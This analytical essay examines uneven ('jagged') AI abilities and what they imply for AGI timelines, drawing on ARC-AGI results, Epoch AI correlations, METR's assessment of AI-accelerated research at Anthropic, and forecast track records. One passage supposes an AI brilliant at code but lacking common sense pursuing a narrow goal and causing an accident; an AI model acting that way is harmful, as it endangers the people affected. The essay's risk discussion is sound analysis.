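According to Karpathy, developers had patched the "strawberry" failure by April 2026. Models that reason before answering can also compare 9.11 with 9.9 correctly by first writing 9.9 as 9.90. Karpathy's new example was a person who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Leading models might say to walk because it's close, even though the same models could restructure a 100,000-line program.

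AI's strongest abilities have improved a great deal since then. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how well computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems, as computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. Both are in mathematics, where RLVR would be expected to produce the strongest abilities, and OpenAI's proof came with a version that a computer can check.

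The ARC-AGI benchmarks help track the other end, using puzzles that people can solve and earlier models mostly couldn't. The third version, from March 2026, puts a system into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard software, which let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, the model scored 99.9%. At medium reasoning effort, the scores were 38.6% and 98.4%.

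Most of the remaining weakness was therefore in what the model could carry forward, and changing the software around it nearly removed the problem. Whether that counts as fixing the model depends on whether the software is considered part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues, similarly, refused to count note-taking as memory. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so a former weakness had become something of a strength. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, again with the special setup.

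Progress on the older ARC-AGI-2 was just as fast. According to Faisal, the winning score in its annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an openly available model and no internet access. Its agents wrote and tested small programs to solve each puzzle. Frieder credits many design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own. This is good evidence that engineers working on a particular gap can close it, but weaker evidence that the gap would have closed without that work as models improved.

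Failures haven't disappeared. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported users' complaints about the model alongside its perfect score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Those ordinary professional tasks are harder than counting letters, though. The car wash example dates from April and the chess puzzles from models of late 2025, so neither shows that the December models fail in the same way. People also look for easy questions that a new model gets wrong, so the famous ones are weak evidence of how often such failures occur.

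### Abilities that rise together

Models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. These data seem to contradict Karpathy's original claim that human abilities are correlated and LLMs' abilities aren't.

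The correlations come partly from comparing models of very different ages, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A 2025 model outperforms one from 2019 at nearly everything, much as a 15-year-old outperforms a 5-year-old. Some of the correlations are also based on as few as five models.

But AI could still be jagged even if its abilities were perfectly correlated across models. Suppose people average 50 on a mathematics test and 90 on some simple puzzles, and three successive models score 40 and 10, then 60 and 30, then 80 and 50. Both scores rise together, but the last model is 30 points ahead of people in mathematics and 40 behind on the puzzles. That is a difference of 70 points, the same as for the first model. An employer can infer from such a correlation that a better model will probably do better on another task too, but not whether it will do well enough.

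The reason scores rise together matters more for the future. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general component accounts for about half the variation in scores, and sets out two explanations that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, improving a single underlying ability raises performance everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers work on each because customers want them all.

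A smaller component offers slight evidence for the contingent explanation, though it was only borderline significant. On that component, Anthropic's Claude models stood out as good at computer-based tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently didn't spread to everything else. If the contingent explanation is right, weak abilities will keep improving only where someone pays for the work.

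### Will jaggedness last?

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in an October 2025 talk that the unevenness may last a long time. Her first reason in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* is that some kinds of work are hard to check. Her example is arranging a family's summer camps, which isn't intellectually taxing but is hard to turn into a reward signal.

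Her other reasons are as much about where AI is used as about the model itself. A programmer can paste a code base into an LLM, but a colleague of hers who manages grants has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to phone for an exception. Nobody tries to trick the AI that scientists use in their own laboratory, but people do try to trick a military system. And some work that seems purely mental depends on physical experience. A veteran of a chemistry laboratory, for example, can give advice by video because he has spent decades tinkering with equipment. These differences would still make AI's usefulness uneven even if a model did equally well on every test. This claim is broader than Karpathy's and probably more durable.

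Toner allows that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and she doesn't think jaggedness means change will be slow or minor. But she disagrees with people who overlook the period before then. Some of them expect "drop-in" remote workers that can do everything a human worker can. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. Even Morris and colleagues take this second possibility seriously, since a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was relatively bad at.

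Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps improving while the worst stays well below human level. The proofs of autumn 2026 support the claim that the best is improving. The ARC-AGI results count against the claim that the worst stays well below human level, at least for puzzles that developers have chosen to work on. Where there is a benchmark, the weakest abilities have recently improved very fast, and an index that caps the highest scores would probably show jaggedness shrinking.

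Automated research could speed this up, but it would need a way to detect each weakness and tell whether a change had helped. That is easy for the car wash question once someone has thought to ask it. It is much harder for managing grants or handling a room full of people with different interests, so those weaknesses would probably be among the last to disappear.

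## What uneven ability means for AGI timelines

In his answer to Fridman, Pichai forecast large effects on society by 2030 and AGI slightly later. People arguing about AGI timelines often confuse three dates. The floor date is when a system's weakest ability reaches human level. The research date is when AI can do most of the work of AI research. The economic date is when AI causes large changes in economic output or employment.

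Because AI's abilities are uneven, the floor date and the research date could be years apart, and the research date could come first. The two dates would fall close together if AI were equally good at everything.

### How one weakness can hold up the rest

Suppose a project has ten steps that take a day each. AI makes nine of them 20 times faster and can't help with the tenth. The nine now take 0.45 days in total and the tenth still takes a day, so the project takes 1.45 days and is about 6.9 times faster. Even if the nine steps took no time at all, the project would be only 10 times faster, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The tenth step takes up 69% of the remaining time, and doubling its speed would make the project 10.5 times faster than it was originally, more than any further speedup of the other nine could.

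Unreliability causes similar problems within a single job. Suppose an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) never catches its own mistakes. If it gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time, it will finish about one job in 200. At 99% per step it finishes 61% of jobs, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. In October 2025, Karpathy called each of these improvements another "nine" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said each nine takes about as much work as the one before. Tesla's self-driving team gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there.

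Karpathy was responding to talk of a "year of agents", and thought "decade" was more accurate. He was comparing agents to an employee or intern you would hire. The agents of the time fell short because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well, and lacked continual learning, so they couldn't be relied on to remember what you told them. Patel asked why this would take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy said "it just feels like a decade to me", an intuition he had formed over about 15 years of watching other people's predictions turn out right or wrong. The problems seemed to him solvable but difficult.

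That is a forecast of the floor date, since an employee who codes well but can't remember instructions isn't much use. Karpathy expected AGI to blend into the roughly 2% growth of the past two and a half centuries, in which case the economic date wouldn't be visible in the statistics.

Hassabis also cares about the floor, but his forecast has moved earlier. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 traced the change in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, which meant mid-2029 to mid-2031. By October he said two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. In four months, the early end of his range moved eight months earlier and the late end moved twenty months earlier. His definition of AGI hadn't changed, so a lower standard doesn't explain the shift.

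### Why peaks might be enough

The ten-step project also supports the opposite conclusion. Once AI has sped up nine steps, people have more time for the tenth, and any improvement there has a larger effect than before. In AI research, the weak step may itself be a research problem. A model with poor long-term memory but excellent coding could help its developers build and test better kinds of memory. The research date would then come first and make the floor date earlier.

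Morris and colleagues give some reasons to expect this. Earlier work suggests that writing and debugging code is a major bottleneck in machine-learning research, so a model that codes well could speed it up even if it had few good ideas. A model that was very good at scheduling experiments and optimising low-level code could also get more research out of the same chips. But they add that the gains depend on whether the model is strongest at the tasks that hold research up. Making an already quick step twenty times faster saves almost no time.

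They also suggest that the economic date could come in two stages. While AI is very jagged, it may mostly complement workers, because people remain valuable wherever it is weak. As its abilities become more even, employers may at first change little, then replace people quickly once AI is cheaper for the whole job. No data support this hypothesis, but if it is right, steady employment figures are poor evidence that the economic date is distant.

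*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is the best-known forecast built on peaks. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised that to about 75% in July. At 65%, the same takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, not counting an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff. The takeoff starts with a peak, fully automated coding, so the scenario could be right about that start even if AI were still bad at many other things.

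### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the most direct evidence on the research date. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

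The main public measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the ratio to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

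METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, wasn't the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on METR's judgment about bottlenecks, which matter most to the argument about weaknesses.

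Doubling the pace of AI progress probably takes a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two to four while training compute still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of compute stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3², or nine, times as much labour.

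Cotra's own estimate was four to nine times, which she raised to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve. Compute is the equivalent here of the slow step in the ten-step project.

Compute for experiments may not have stayed the same, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

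software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Tripling progress takes 7.4 times the labour if compute stays the same, but only three times the labour if compute triples too. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give its researchers more compute once AI let them run more experiments, so Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments can take a growing share of a company's compute without training runs growing any faster.

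Counts of code are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that researchers were therefore more than twice as productive, provided the new code was as good as the old. A commenter on Kwa's note argued that if half the job isn't coding and nothing can substitute for that half, researchers who used their time well would produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise suggests either that the rest of the job limits researchers less than this or that much of the extra code adds little.

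The research date had not arrived by October 2026. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". But the acceleration began before full automation, as people who stress AI's peak abilities had predicted.

How much a speed-up moves the floor date depends on whether it reaches the weak abilities. Suppose Karpathy's estimate of a decade was right at the pace of October 2025. If all the remaining work then went twice as fast, it would take five years and end in late 2030, near Pichai's date. If only half of it sped up, and the rest, such as continual learning, stayed at the old pace, it would take seven and a half years and end in 2033. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so we can't tell from its figure which case is closer to the truth. It also didn't measure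 economic effects.

### Paid work and past forecasts

The Remote Labor Index is a closer guide to the economic date. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and two other leading models scored about 21%.

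That is a huge rise in thirteen months, on work that no program can grade. But nearly six in ten projects still fall below a professional's standard, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones will has to check them all. By Karpathy's count, the best agent hasn't reached its first nine, which is 90% reliability. A freelance project also comes with a brief and a defined product to deliver, whereas many jobs consist largely of working out what to do. So the result suggests that the economic date for this sort of work may be close, but it doesn't show that the date has arrived.

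Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Todd himself, AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
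| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
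| Effects on GDP and employment | Not large by now (most forecasters) | Not large |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most but still far too low. The worst forecast was in mathematics, where the median guess in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize-type problem in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have done so in September 2026.

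The forecasts were most wrong about AI's strongest abilities. They were only slightly low on how much people would use AI at work, and roughly right that GDP and employment would not yet change much. Anyone who had treated "AGI timelines" as one quantity would have been badly wrong about either mathematics or the economy. Todd's results are a good reason to distrust late research dates, but they are little evidence about a system's weakest ability, which none of the measures tracks. The only forecast he thought might prove too high was for revenue ($225 billion by the end of 2026) rather than ability.

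### Organisations and the "growing chasm"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold, as Kapoor and Narayanan argued earlier, that people and organisations will set the pace of that transformation. For example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They add that regulators could also find ways to make testing faster. Of the ten steps, the slow one belongs to an institution, so a better model alone can't speed it up.

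The last row of Todd's table fits this view well, but it also fits a delay that is about to end. The economic date could come years after the research date, and improving AI's weakest abilities wouldn't necessarily bring the economic date closer.

Their other argument concerns the research date itself. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This result helps balance METR's figure, which covers only easily checked tasks. The two findings are compatible, because AI can double a laboratory's pace while people still choose the problems.

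Whether the gap is growing depends on how you measure it. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by autumn 2026, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3%. The gap widened from about 38 percentage points to 53, but the mathematics score fell from 16 times the freelance score to just over twice. Todd attributes some of his own errors to overlooking that, on the kind of curve AI progress tends to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The freelance projects are also only partly open-ended, so agents could catch up on them and still write research papers that reviewers reject.

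### Watching particular peaks

Someone who tracked only the floor could miss a dangerous change. In the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, the floor didn't move between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the mathematics score rose to full marks. If the ability that rose had been finding flaws in software, tracking the floor would not have revealed the change. Morris and colleagues worry about that case in particular, because a sudden improvement could endanger power grids or banks before defenders had caught up.

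An AI system's weakest abilities still matter, because few catastrophes depend on a single skill. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and subject knowledge, so a system that already excels at one becomes more dangerous as it improves at the other. Weaknesses can reduce or increase risk. A system that can't plan across different fields needs people to fill the gaps, which gives them chances to stop it. A system that is brilliant at code but has no common sense may pursue a narrow goal and cause an accident that a system with more even abilities would have predicted.

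AI research is the ability most worth tracking for timelines, since it could raise all the others. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, gives a guess that AI was making Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, and describes such estimates as among the most useful signs of how close full automation was. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for faster progress. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

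The warning may have been available earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said that these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A month before, Hassabis had estimated that AGI was three to five years away.
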